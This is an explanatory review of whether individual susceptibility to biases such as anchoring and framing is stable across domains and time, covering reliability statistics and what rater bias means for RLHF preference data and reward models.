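# Are individual human biases stable across domains, and why that matters for feedback

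## What it means for a bias to be stable in a person

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgements or choices from a stated standard, such as the laws of probability or the facts of a case. "Systematic" means that the errors tend to go in the same direction, as when someone repeatedly guesses too high, rather than varying randomly from one question to the next. Psychologists have studied these biases intensively since the 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published their first work on them, and one textbook lists 53.

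In most of this research, experimenters give one version of a problem to one group and a second version to another, then measure the bias as the difference between the groups' answers. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, warns that such comparisons can lead people to infer falsely that every individual has the bias, and to the same extent. Group comparisons can't show whether people differ in their biases or whether a person has the same bias across subjects. This matters in practice because companies train AI systems partly on the judgements of raters, people who score or compare the systems' outputs. A developer who knew how a particular rater leaned could in principle correct for it.

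### Framing, anchoring and overconfidence

Framing is the tendency of people's choices to change when the same options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. A second version of the problem describes the same programmes by their deaths. Under the first, 400 people die for certain. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. With this wording, most people prefer the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals in choices about money, both hypothetical and real.

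Consistency requires a person to make the same choice when the same outcomes are described in two different ways. Neither choice is wrong on its own, so a person violates this standard only by answering the two versions differently. An experimenter who shows each participant only one version can therefore detect the bias in the group but cannot tell whether any particular participant has it.

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand. Berthet asked 163 French undergraduates for estimates such as the average number of babies born per day in France. The students then judged whether the true figure was higher or lower than a second number, the anchor, and estimated again. Each anchor was the student's own first answer multiplied by a preset factor, so it held no information about births. A student who first answered 1,000, saw an anchor of 1,800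 and revised the estimate to 1,400 would have violated the rule that an estimate should move only in response to relevant evidence. A student who assumed that the experimenter had picked the anchor for a good reason might defend the revision, so anyone describing the bias has to state the standard it violates.

Overconfidence here mainly means being more confident than accurate. To measure it, researchers ask participants general-knowledge questions with two options and have them rate their confidence in each answer from 50 per cent (a pure guess) to 100 per cent (certainty). Someone who reports 80 per cent confidence on average but gets only 15 of 25 questions right, or 60 per cent, is overconfident by 20 points. A person is well calibrated if, across many answers, their stated confidence matches the share they get right.

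### Items, domains, biases and time

A susceptibility score measures how strongly a person shows one bias, and researchers compute it from that person's answers. People who call such a score "stable" may mean any of four things.

The narrowest kind of stability is across the items of a single test. Berthet's framing test used four problems, about an unusual disease, a rise in income tax, the sale of an apartment and food poisoning in an African village. If susceptibility to framing is stable across items, a student whose choice follows the wording in the disease problem will tend to follow it in the tax problem. If it is not, we learn little about the student from the total score, because four other problems would have ranked the students differently.

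A domain is the subject matter or kind of task in which someone makes a judgement, such as medicine, money or code. Berthet's four framing problems span health, taxes and property, so a single average over them rests on the assumption that they measure the same bias. Testing that assumption requires several items in each domain and a comparison of each person's scores across domains. A physician who has worked with both survival and mortality figures for years might be unaffected by which one is presented, yet still be swayed by the wording of a pension offer.

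People who anchor strongly may also tend to be overconfident and prone to framing. If so, they would have a general proneness to bias, somewhat like general intelligence. In a review, Berthet reports low correlations between measures of different biases and takes them as a sign that no such general factor exists, although noisy scores would lower those correlations even if it did.

Then there is time: whether the person who scores high today will score high next month, or in ten years.

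A bias can be stable over time without being stable across domains. Someone could anchor heavily on population figures at age 20 and again at 40, but never anchor on prices. Retesting people on the same questionnaire many years later therefore doesn't show whether their biases extend to other domains. A bias is trait-like if people keep roughly the same rank order across items, domains and time, and task-specific if their order changes with the task or the wording.

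### Rank order, averages and passing states

People can keep the same rank order on a bias even when the group's average changes. If a class takes a course on judgement and every student's overconfidence falls by 20 points, the average falls but the students' rank order stays the same. A group's average can also stay the same while its members change rank. Research on individual differences mostly concerns rank order, but a developer who wants to correct a particular rater also needs the size of that rater's bias to stay the same. In the class example, a correction estimated before the course would be too large for every student afterwards.

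A bias can be large on average even if people do not reliably differ in it. For example, four people might each answer two sets of anchoring questions. Each score is the percentage of the distance to the anchor that the person's estimates move, so 0 means the anchor has no influence and 100 means the person adopts it as their estimate. The invented scores describe two cases, one in which the four people are much alike and one in which they differ widely.

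| Person | Alike, first set | Alike, second set | Different, first set | Different, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 44 | 48 | 5 | 10 |
| Ben | 48 | 56 | 35 | 30 |
| Carla | 52 | 44 | 65 | 70 |
| David | 56 | 52 | 95 | 90 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The average score is 50 in every column. When the four people are alike, they all show a strong bias, but the correlation between the two sets is exactly zero. Carla, for example, has the second-highest score on the first set and the lowest on the second. The first set doesn't help predict who will anchor more on the second, so the best forecast for each person is the group average. When the people differ widely, the correlation is 0.99, and a forecast of 50 would be badly wrong for Ana and David.

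An experimenter who cares only about the group would still prefer the people who are alike, because they give a larger effect size. A common measure of effect size divides the average effect by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores around the average. On the first set of questions, that gives 50/5.2, or about 9.7, for the similar people and 50/38.7, or about 1.3, for the different ones. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* raises the possibility that the tasks that became standard in psychology because they yield a group effect every time are the ones on which people differ least. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named this problem in *The reliability paradox*. Reliability here is the share of the variance in a score that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error.

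The usual example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and find blue ink harder to name when the word is "red". This interference appears even in small samples. Yet *Reliability and statistical power* points out that when the same people take the task twice, their two scores often correlate weakly. Many of the tasks in this literature measure reaction-time differences of a few dozen milliseconds, and biases of judgement may not behave the same way. Still, the fact that a bias is well known and easy to replicate is not evidence that it reliably distinguishes between people.

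Items answered in one sitting can agree with each other even when the bias they measure is not stable. A person who slept badly may anchor on every question that afternoon and on none the following week. A researcher who tested them only that afternoon would mistake a passing state for a trait. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports a study of more than 250 people who completed a battery of tasks over several days, and concludes that measuring trait-like stability may require data from more than one session.

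### How human feedback trains an AI model

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. That alone does not make it helpful or safe, so developers train it further, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a procedure in which raters first rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness. In the simplest case, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. Some projects instead collect numerical ratings of single responses. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on the labels or ratings to predict how good a new response is. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips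 the reward model and trains the language model on the preference labels.

The step from labels to scores usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a single scale:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A, and the logistic function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73 per cent if A leads by one point and 88 per cent if it leads by two. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A leads by two points and the rater chose A, the loss for that label is 0.13. If the rater chose B, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes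 the two scores closer together.

The formula has no term for the rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of "annotator effects" among the model's assumptions, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. If two raters compare pairs of equally good responses, one of which has a confident tone, one rater might pick the confident response 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. With equal numbers of labels from each, the pooled share is 70 per cent, which the formula converts into a lead of 0.85 points for confidence. The first rater's own labels would imply a lead of 2.2 points and the second rater's a lead of zero, so the pooled figure describes neither of them. The reward model also learns to score confident responses higher, even though they are no better. Extensions of Bradley–Terry with separate parameters for each rater exist, but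 the basic version treats all labels as if one person had supplied them, and direct preference optimization has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooling many evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference".

Developers still collect such data. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training.

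Cheaper substitutes are replacing some human preference labels. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on either human or AI-generated preference data at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one for helpfulness about one cent. At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. At $13,000, the human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but on summarization for none. An AI judge decided which responses were better, though it agreed with two human judges roughly as often as the two humans agreed with each other. Other developers buy no new labels. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, takes its rewards from an existing open reward model. Human labels are still used but are expensive, and a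 developer who can afford only a few thousand of them has more reason to care who gave them.

### From medical answers to code

A preference for confident tone is a plausible bias to correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one form of it, raters preferring fluent wrong answers, among the common sources of error in preference data. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tone on 800 online workers. Each worker read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement, in hedged, neutral or confident wording, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. Confident wording cut the odds that a worker reported an error by nearly 40 per cent compared with neutral wording, while agreement with the verdict and trust in the system barely changed. The average effect is clear, but because each worker saw only one explanation, the experiment cannot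 show whether tone affects some people more than others, or whether the same people would respond to it in another domain.

Consistent answers from one rater would not be enough to show that the rater has a stable bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether raters have stable preferences before personalising reward models to them. They also describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Such a rater may give the same answers for months and be unbiased by that definition, even though the developer meant something else by "helpful".

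Suppose a developer finds, over many items and several sessions, that one rater chooses the confident answer 90 per cent of the time when two medical answers are equally good. If the rater has the same bias when judging code, the developer can estimate the 2.2-point pull of confidence once and subtract it from everything the rater labels. But if the rater runs the code and ignores the prose around it, their choices between equally good programs will split evenly. After the subtraction, those even splits would count as evidence that the confidently presented program is 2.2 points worse, and the reward model would learn a bias against confidence that the rater doesn't have.

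## How a bias is measured in one person

A group experiment cannot show whether a particular participant has the bias. To score one person, a researcher needs either a second answer from that person or a question on which a single answer can be wrong by itself.

Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, sort bias tasks into three types on this basis. In Type A tasks, one answer is enough to show a bias. Anyone who rates two events happening together as more probable than one of them alone breaks a law of probability. Overconfidence is also Type A, although researchers average it over many questions. Type B tasks require two answers from the same person, such as their choices under both wordings of a framing problem. Type C tasks compare groups. For example, to study status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the current option, experimenters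 typically tell only one of two groups which option is current. The experiment on confidently worded AI explanations was also Type C.

Researchers preferred to compare groups because they mainly wanted to show that the biases existed at all, and because they expected more spontaneous answers from people who saw only one version (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023, *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*). But group comparisons can mislead. In an experiment by Michael Birnbaum, one group rated the number 9 as larger than another group rated 221 (described in Lambdin and Shaffer, 2009, *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*). Birnbaum attributes this to people comparing 9 with other single-digit numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers.

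### Showing both versions to the same person

The simplest way to turn a group experiment into a measure of one person's bias is to give everyone both versions. But people who recognise the second version may repeat their first answer on purpose. Their framing score would then be zero, even if the wording would have swayed them had they seen only one version. Test designers therefore often place the two versions far apart in a questionnaire, or wait a week between them.

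Lambdin and Shaffer gave both versions of the disease problem to 89 students. Of these, 62 per cent chose the certain option when the problem described lives saved and 34 per cent when it described deaths, a gap of 28 points. When only the version each student had seen first was counted, which turns the same data into a comparison between groups, the gap was 49 points. Counting both answers from each student therefore made the effect much smaller but did not remove it. Yet few people can tell what such problems test. Of 72 other students asked to guess the purpose of the disease problem, 32 per cent succeeded under lenient marking, and for two other classic problems 7 and 3 per cent did.

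Hiding the link between the versions may not help much either. In *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) ran three experiments. They could measure framing effects without filler questions or a delay, and found no convincing evidence that hiding the link was worthwhile. This eases the earlier worry about framing, but they also doubt that readers take the two versions to mean the same thing. If readers don't, someone who changes their answer between versions may be responding to a difference in meaning rather than making an error.

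Other biases, such as status quo bias, are harder to measure in one person. If people answer a neutral question first, their answer can become the status quo for the next one. Aczel and colleagues describe an attempt to avoid this with gambles on coloured balls, but people still chose the same way in 65 to 92 per cent of decisions. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known, is easier to measure. Berthet had students answer a question and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, later told them whether they had been right, and asked them to recall the rating. A student who had reported 3, learned that the answer was correct and remembered reporting 4 would score one point of hindsight bias.

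### Which answers count as biased

A scoring rule can go wrong even when it uses two answers from the same person. Aczel and colleagues discuss a test of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it. People say whether they would keep watching a dull film on hotel television if they had paid $6.95 for it, and whether they would if it was free. Someone who would keep watching only the paid film shows the fallacy, and someone who gives the same answer both times does not. The published rule gave no score to a person who would keep watching only the free film. Marking that person as biased would be wrong, because paying made them less willing to keep watching, but marking them as unbiased would reward an odd inconsistency.

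Framing tests have a similar problem. One widely used test takes the absolute difference between a person's ratings of two versions of the same problem. This score measures inconsistency of any kind, including random error. Suppose someone answers carelessly on a six-point scale and the differences on four problems are +2, −2, +1 and −1. The average absolute difference is 1.5, which looks like a framing effect, but the average signed difference is zero. Berthet argues for using the signed difference because the theory predicts that people take more risks when a problem describes losses.

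### Reliability and the number of items

A student who tossed a coin for both versions of the disease problem would switch in the predicted direction one time in four. With only one pair of answers, a researcher can't tell that student from one influenced by the wording. Researchers therefore use several problems and check how well the answers agree.

In the standard theory, each observed score is the sum of a true score, meaning the average a person would get over endless repetitions, and measurement error. Reliability is then:

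reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

The usual minimum is .70. Researchers can't observe true scores, so they estimate reliability from the agreement between items or between sessions. The most widely reported estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one session. For a test of k items:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

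If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others, the variance of the total exceeds that sum and alpha rises. *Part II* (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021) describes alpha as a lower bound on reliability, so the true reliability may be higher.

The Spearman–Brown formula shows how reliability grows with the number of items. If n comparable items have an average correlation of r with each other:

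reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A low reliability (alpha) may mean only that the test was short. Six items with an inter-item correlation of .10 have a reliability of 0.6/1.5, or .40. At that correlation, a test needs 21 items to reach .70, and a framing test would need 42 questions because each item has two versions. If the correlation is .30, six items have a reliability of 1.8/2.5, or .72.

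A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that reliability approaches 1 as a test gets longer, however many separate traits its items measure. Suppose an anchoring test has ten medical items and ten items about prices. Items correlate at .30 within each domain and at zero across domains, so anchoring on medical figures is unrelated to anchoring on prices. The average correlation over all pairs of items is still .14, which gives an alpha of about .77. A researcher who looked only at alpha might conclude that the test measured a general tendency to anchor.

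### Correcting correlations for unreliability

Measurement error also hides relationships between scores. If someone's medical and financial scores both contain a lot of noise, they will correlate weakly even if the underlying tendencies are closely related. Charles Spearman's correction, from 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

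When corrected for measurement error, an observed correlation of .20 between two scores with reliabilities of .70 becomes .20/.70, or about .29. If both reliabilities are .40, as for the six weakly related items, the same .20 becomes .50. A low correlation between domains is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the scores are.

When Hedge and colleagues compared two tasks in which people must hold back a keypress, the correction raised the correlation from .52 to .90. They caution that the corrected figure is only an estimate. In a sample of 100 people, an observed correlation of .20 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0 to .38, and dividing by .70 raises the upper end to about .55. Because alpha is a lower bound on reliability, using it in the correction can also make the result too high.

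### Strong effects that rank people poorly

Hedge and colleagues coined the term "reliability paradox" after testing students on seven standard laboratory tasks twice, about three weeks apart. The retest coefficients for the Stroop effect were .60 and .66 in two separate samples. For the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it, they were .40 and .57. In a task with large letters made up of small ones, people reliably responded faster to the large letter, but the retest coefficient for this advantage was zero. The students were not simply careless, since their answers to an impulsivity questionnaire had coefficients between .70 and .91.

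As with the invented anchoring scores, real differences between people lower the effect size but make the ranking more consistent. Measurement error also adds to the spread. For example, two invented tasks both slow people by 50 milliseconds on average. In the first, the variance of true scores is 100 and the error variance is 300, so the standard deviation of observed scores is 20, the effect size is 2.5 and the reliability is .25. In the second, the variances are 1,200 and 400, so the standard deviation is 40, the effect size falls to 1.25 and the reliability rises to .75.

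A task with a strong effect can still rank people well. *Reliability and statistical power* explains that effect size depends on the sum of the two variances and reliability on their ratio, so neither determines the other. It also notes that studies of the paradox have mostly used tasks scored as a difference between two conditions, and such scores tend to be less reliable than their components. In the first flanker sample, reaction times in the two conditions had reliabilities of .74 and .66, but the difference between them had a reliability of only .40. Subtraction removes much of what the two measurements share, including real differences between people in general speed, and leaves the errors of both.

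A framing score is a difference too, between a person's ratings of the gain and loss versions. If the ratings of each version have a reliability of .80, correlate at .60 and have equal variance, the reliability of their difference is (.80 − .60)/(1 − .60), or .50. Better test design can make difference scores more reliable. The experiments in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* used tasks modified to make people process the conflicting information, and produced reliable individual scores in under 100 trials per task. Designers of framing tests have included more problems and replaced the choice between two options with a six-point scale.

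### Splitting the variance between people

Reliability depends on which differences count as real. If someone anchors on medical figures but not on prices, that difference is real to a researcher interested in medical judgement and a nuisance to one looking for a general trait. Generalizability theory deals with this by splitting the variance into parts. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, explain the method for recordings of the brain and heart, but it applies equally to bias scores. For the question of stability, four parts matter:

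variance between people = person + person-by-domain + person-by-occasion + error

The person part covers differences between people that hold across domains and occasions. The person-by-domain part is large if different people are susceptible in different domains, and the person-by-occasion part is large if people's rank order changes from day to day. Error is whatever remains, including how one person happens to read one item. A study can separate these parts only if it tests the same people in several domains on several occasions, with several items per domain each time.

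| Design | What it can estimate separately | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One domain, one session | Error | Person, person-by-domain and person-by-occasion |
| Several domains, one session | Person-by-domain and error | Person and person-by-occasion |
| One domain, several sessions | Person-by-occasion and error | Person and person-by-domain |
| Several domains, several sessions | All four parts | None of the four |

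Rocha and colleagues call a source of variation "hidden" when a study samples only one instance of it, and they warn that leaving such sources out tends to make reliability look too high. Suppose that, for a single item, the person part is 10, person-by-domain 15, person-by-occasion 5 and error 70. Averaging ten items cuts the error to 7, so the total variance of a ten-item score in one domain is 37. From these figures one can work out how strongly two such scores, based on different items, would correlate:

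- in the same domain on the same day, 30/37, or .81
- in the same domain on another day, 25/37, or .68
- in another domain on the same day, 15/37, or .41
- in another domain on another day, 10/37, or .27

A researcher with only the first two results would see a score that is reliable and stable over time, although it poorly predicts bias in other domains. Spreading the same ten items over five domains would reduce the person-by-domain variance in the average score from 15 to 3 and raise the share of variance due to the general trait from 27 to 40 per cent.

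All these figures concern rank order, so they ignore differences in the average between domains. Generalizability theory also has a stricter measure, the dependability coefficient, which counts such differences as error. A developer who plans to subtract the same amount from a rater's scores in every domain needs this one.

### What the published measures look like

Berthet and de Gardelle searched for tasks that score individuals on a bias and put the materials online as the Heuristics-and-Biases Inventory. Their review covers 41 biases, 108 studies and 58,808 participants. Of the 78 studies that used tests with several items, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. For some biases, including loss aversion and the illusion of control, they found only single-item tasks, so it isn't possible to check whether a person's scores are consistent across items.

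They conclude that reliability, where reported, is most often above .70, though only a narrow majority of the internal-consistency figures they list (47 of 86) reach that level. They single out framing and the sunk cost fallacy as exceptions with repeatedly low values. For sunk cost, a two-item test had a reliability of .03 and an eight-item test .76, but two ten-item tests had only .54 and .38, so test length doesn't fully explain the differences. Reliability also varies widely within other biases. For belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, it ranges from −.15 to .82. A negative value means that the items tended to correlate negatively with each other. It therefore makes little sense to say that a bias can or can't be measured reliably without naming the test and the people who took it.

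The 64 studies that gave no reliability figure may have had lower reliability, and Berthet and de Gardelle acknowledge that publication bias may have inflated their estimate. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* examines three collections, each with more than 30,000 published alphas, and finds more values at exactly .70 than legitimate measurement practices can explain. Possible causes include researchers adjusting a test to suit one sample and journals favouring results that meet the .70 threshold. The collections cover psychological measures in general, so they don't show how far the figures for bias tests are inflated.

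These figures measure agreement between items. Only two of the studies in the review also retested the same people to see whether their scores lasted.

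## Experiments that repeat anchoring and framing on different material

Anchoring has a large effect on average. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier results) of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after a correction for publication bias. About half of the effect sizes compare people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one. In such a comparison, if estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.83 means that about 80 per cent of the high-anchor group answer above the low-anchor group's average.

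The anchoring effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, when people merely happen to notice it, or when they have an incentive to be accurate. But these results don't show whether the same people anchor strongly each time.

### Scoring one anchored estimate

Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, asked some people whether the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, is higher or lower than 5,332 metres, and then how high it is. The true height is 2,962 metres. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, compared four ways of turning such an answer into a susceptibility score. Four invented answers to the Zugspitze question would score as follows:

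| Estimate (metres) | Adjustment | Absolute adjustment | 0–1 score | Restricted 0–1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 668 | 668 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 4,800 | −532 | 532 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3,200 | −2,132 | 2,132 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | −3,332 | 3,332 | 1.41 | 1 |

Adjustment is the estimate minus the anchor, and absolute adjustment drops the minus sign. The 0–1 score divides the adjustment by the distance from the anchor to the true value:

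0–1 score = (estimate − anchor) / (true value − anchor)

Someone who repeats the anchor scores 0 and someone who gives the right answer scores 1, so a low score means strong anchoring. The restricted version sets negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1.

The person who answers 2,000 metres scores as more resistant to the anchor on absolute adjustment than the person who comes within 240 metres of the truth. The first person may have ignored the anchor, or may just think German mountains are low. A researcher who asks only one question cannot tell these explanations apart, whichever score they use.

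### How well anchoring scores agree

Röseler and colleagues collected the raw data of 96 anchoring studies. In 41 of them, with 9,825 participants in total, each person answered more than one usable question. The typical study had 151 participants and six questions. The team calculated the inter-item correlation for each study and each type of score. This gave 146 correlations, because the two 0–1 scores require a true value and only 32 of the studies had one.

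The 146 correlations averaged .126. The type of score made little difference, with averages from .11 for absolute adjustment to .16 for the restricted 0–1 score. Only 33 correlations exceeded .3, the level the team considers desirable for reliable measurement.

A correlation of .126 means that a person's score on one question explains less than 2 per cent of the variance in scores on another. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a six-question test would have a reliability of .46, and reaching .70 would take 17 questions. Inter-item correlations were not clearly higher or lower in studies with stronger anchoring effects, so choosing experiments with weaker effects would probably not improve reliability.

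Even the higher correlations may not reflect anchoring. Röseler and colleagues give the example of two questions with true values of 10 and 50 and anchors of 20 and 100. Suppose one person knows both answers, and another overestimates everything by half and answers 15 and 75. The first person scores 1 on both questions and the second scores 0.5 on both. Each person's scores match perfectly across the questions, and the second person looks consistently susceptible to anchoring, although the anchors changed neither person's answers. Anyone who tends to guess high will seem to anchor strongly when all the anchors are too high.

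This seems to have happened often. In studies where people's raw estimates agreed more closely across questions, their absolute adjustments also tended to agree more closely (r = .74). Questions on similar subjects cause a related problem. Someone who knows a lot about rivers will stay close to the truth on every question about river lengths, and this knowledge will count as resistance to anchors in their anchoring score.

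Two studies had high inter-item correlations even though their susceptibility scores were largely unrelated to how high people guessed, but neither is convincing. The highest value, .93, comes from an experiment in which people saw one anchor and then stated what they would pay for three hotels all at once, which is close to asking one question three times. In the other study, people estimated the number of African members of the United Nations, the year the telephone was invented and the top speed of a house cat. The inter-item correlation was .75 with the 0–1 score but −.11 with absolute adjustment. If the same people had anchored more strongly on all three questions, the correlation should have been high with both measures.

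Weber and Röseler designed their study to avoid these problems. They wrote 18 questions on varied subjects, including the average weight of a male polar bear and the number of sugar cubes in a bottle of cola, and later dropped one because of an error in its unit. Each of the 78 participants saw both high anchors (1.8 times the true value) and low anchors (the true value divided by 1.8). The researchers explained anchoring beforehand and asked participants to resist it, but the anchors still shifted the average answer on 14 of the 17 remaining questions.

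Individuals' scores showed little or no consistency across questions. Cronbach's alpha was negative for three of the four scores and .15 for the restricted 0–1 score. If the 17 questions had correlated at .126, the average in the larger analysis, alpha would have been .71. With a sample of 78, the results are compatible with a true alpha of about .40, but not .70.

Some of this failure may come from the scores. One question asked for the shortest distance between Russia and the United States (4 kilometres), and some participants saw an anchor of 7. Someone who doesn't think of Alaska may well answer 2,000 kilometres, which gives a 0–1 score of −664. The restricted version turns this into 0, the same score as someone who repeats the anchor, although the answer is nowhere near 7. Weber and Röseler name the uneven range of plausible answers as a possible cause of the low reliability. Their results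 are therefore stronger evidence that the existing scores are flawed than that people don't differ.

Röseler and colleagues leave several explanations open. Everyone may anchor about equally, susceptibility may change too quickly for a test to capture, or other influences on people's estimates may hide it. Their analysis was exploratory, and most of its data came from studies published after 2015. It included no experts, so it cannot show whether people who know a subject well differ more consistently in how much they anchor.

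### Giving an estimate before seeing the anchor

Other researchers do report reliable anchoring scores, and they use a different design. Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, asked 236 undergraduates 24 general-knowledge questions, such as how many keys a concert grand piano has. As in Berthet's anchoring test, the students gave their own estimates first and then estimated again after seeing anchors based on those answers, here 20 to 80 per cent higher or lower. The score for each question is:

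anchoring effect = 100 × (second estimate − first estimate) / first estimate

Teovanović measured anchoring as the percentage by which students changed their first answer after seeing an anchor. A student who first answers 50 keys, sees an anchor of 60 and changes the answer to 55 has an anchoring effect of 10 per cent. For low anchors, which pull answers down, Teovanović dropped the minus sign before averaging. The average effect was 21 per cent, and students changed their answer toward the anchor in 55 per cent of cases.

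This design removes a weakness of the classic one by setting the anchor relative to each student's own estimate, so it is the same percentage away for students who guess high and those who guess low. Alpha was .71. Berthet found a reliability of .68 with 12 questions. The review by Berthet and de Gardelle lists reliabilities of .48 for eight questions, .67 and .75 for tests with eight pairs of questions, and .77 for 24 questions. The .77 comes from the same wider project as Teovanović's experiment.

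Much of the apparent disagreement between these results and those of Röseler's group comes from the length of the tests. The average correlation between Teovanović's questions was .11, slightly below the .126 for classic experiments. At .126, a classic test with 24 questions would have a reliability of .78. Berthet's result implies an average correlation of about .15, only slightly higher. The two sides therefore disagree more about how to interpret the correlations than about how large they are.

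Röseler and colleagues left such designs out of their analysis because they think the scores do not measure susceptibility to anchors. Someone who has already written down an estimate can stay close to that number or to the experimenter's. Staying close to their own could equally mean that they resist anchoring or that they are anchored on their own answer. The procedure closely resembles experiments on advice, in which people make a judgement, hear another person's opinion and may then revise. Röseler and colleagues conclude that the score measures how much weight people give to outside advice relative to their own view.

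Some details of Teovanović's experiment fit this reading. The instructions allowed students to change their minds but did not require it. A student who dislikes revising answers would score near zero on many questions, and this alone would make scores correlate across questions. The only personality trait that correlated with the score was openness to experience, at .24. Teovanović explains this as a general readiness to consider other points of view, which could just as well describe someone who takes advice.

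Classic anchoring may also involve taking a number as a hint. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker or absent effects for random numbers, as one would expect if people partly treat an anchor as information. Anchoring is therefore less distinct from taking advice than Röseler's group suggests. Giving the same people both kinds of task and correlating their scores would test this directly, but neither Teovanović nor Berthet did so. Until someone does, a reliable score from an estimate-first test is evidence of how readily a person revises an answer, but not of how they would respond to a number seen before forming a view.

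### The search for an anchoring-prone personality

If susceptibility to anchoring were a trait, it might correlate with other traits. Many researchers have looked for links with the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), but their results conflict. Schindler, Querengässer and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships between the anchoring effect*, describe earlier studies that disagree on whether strong anchoring is linked to high or low openness, and to high or low conscientiousness.

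Schindler and colleagues tested about 1,000 people, mostly young German medical students, on four questions, two with high anchors and two with low ones. The correlations between anchoring and the Big Five personality traits ranged from −.07 to .04. For four of the traits, the data were 12 to 25 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one, but for openness this ratio (the Bayes factor) was only 2.7. A preregistered study with 945 participants, *Are Big Five Traits and Facets Associated With Anchoring Susceptibility?*, also found no significant relationship between anchoring and any of the five traits or their narrower facets.

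Unreliable scores could produce such results only if they were very unreliable. Suppose that Schindler's four questions correlated at .126, so that their total had a reliability of .37, and that the personality scales had a reliability of .80. A true correlation of .30 between anchoring and a trait would then appear as about .16, which would be easy to detect in a sample of 1,000. So either the true relationships are weaker than .30 or the four questions measured almost nothing about individuals. The second explanation is plausible, because when Schindler and colleagues ranked people by how close they stayed to the anchor on each question, the correlations between the rankings ran from −.03 to .10.

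Teovanović's score was more reliable, yet it had almost no correlation with intelligence (.03) or with a short test of whether people resist an intuitive wrong answer (.00). But among the 37 students who solved at least one of the three problems on that test, the more intelligent ones anchored less, with a correlation of −.51. Teovanović takes this as a sign that some people start from the anchor and deliberately adjust away from it, and that more intelligent people adjust further. He advises caution because the group was small and the short test unreliable.

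The adjustment model of anchoring treats the strength of adjustment as a characteristic of the person, which is one reason to expect stable differences. A formal version of the model predicts that people with less time will stay closer to the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants. The anchoring effect disappeared in the two studies that replaced the usual typed number with a visual scale or a choice between two options. If changing how people respond can remove the average effect, a person's score on one kind of task is a poor predictor of their behaviour on another.

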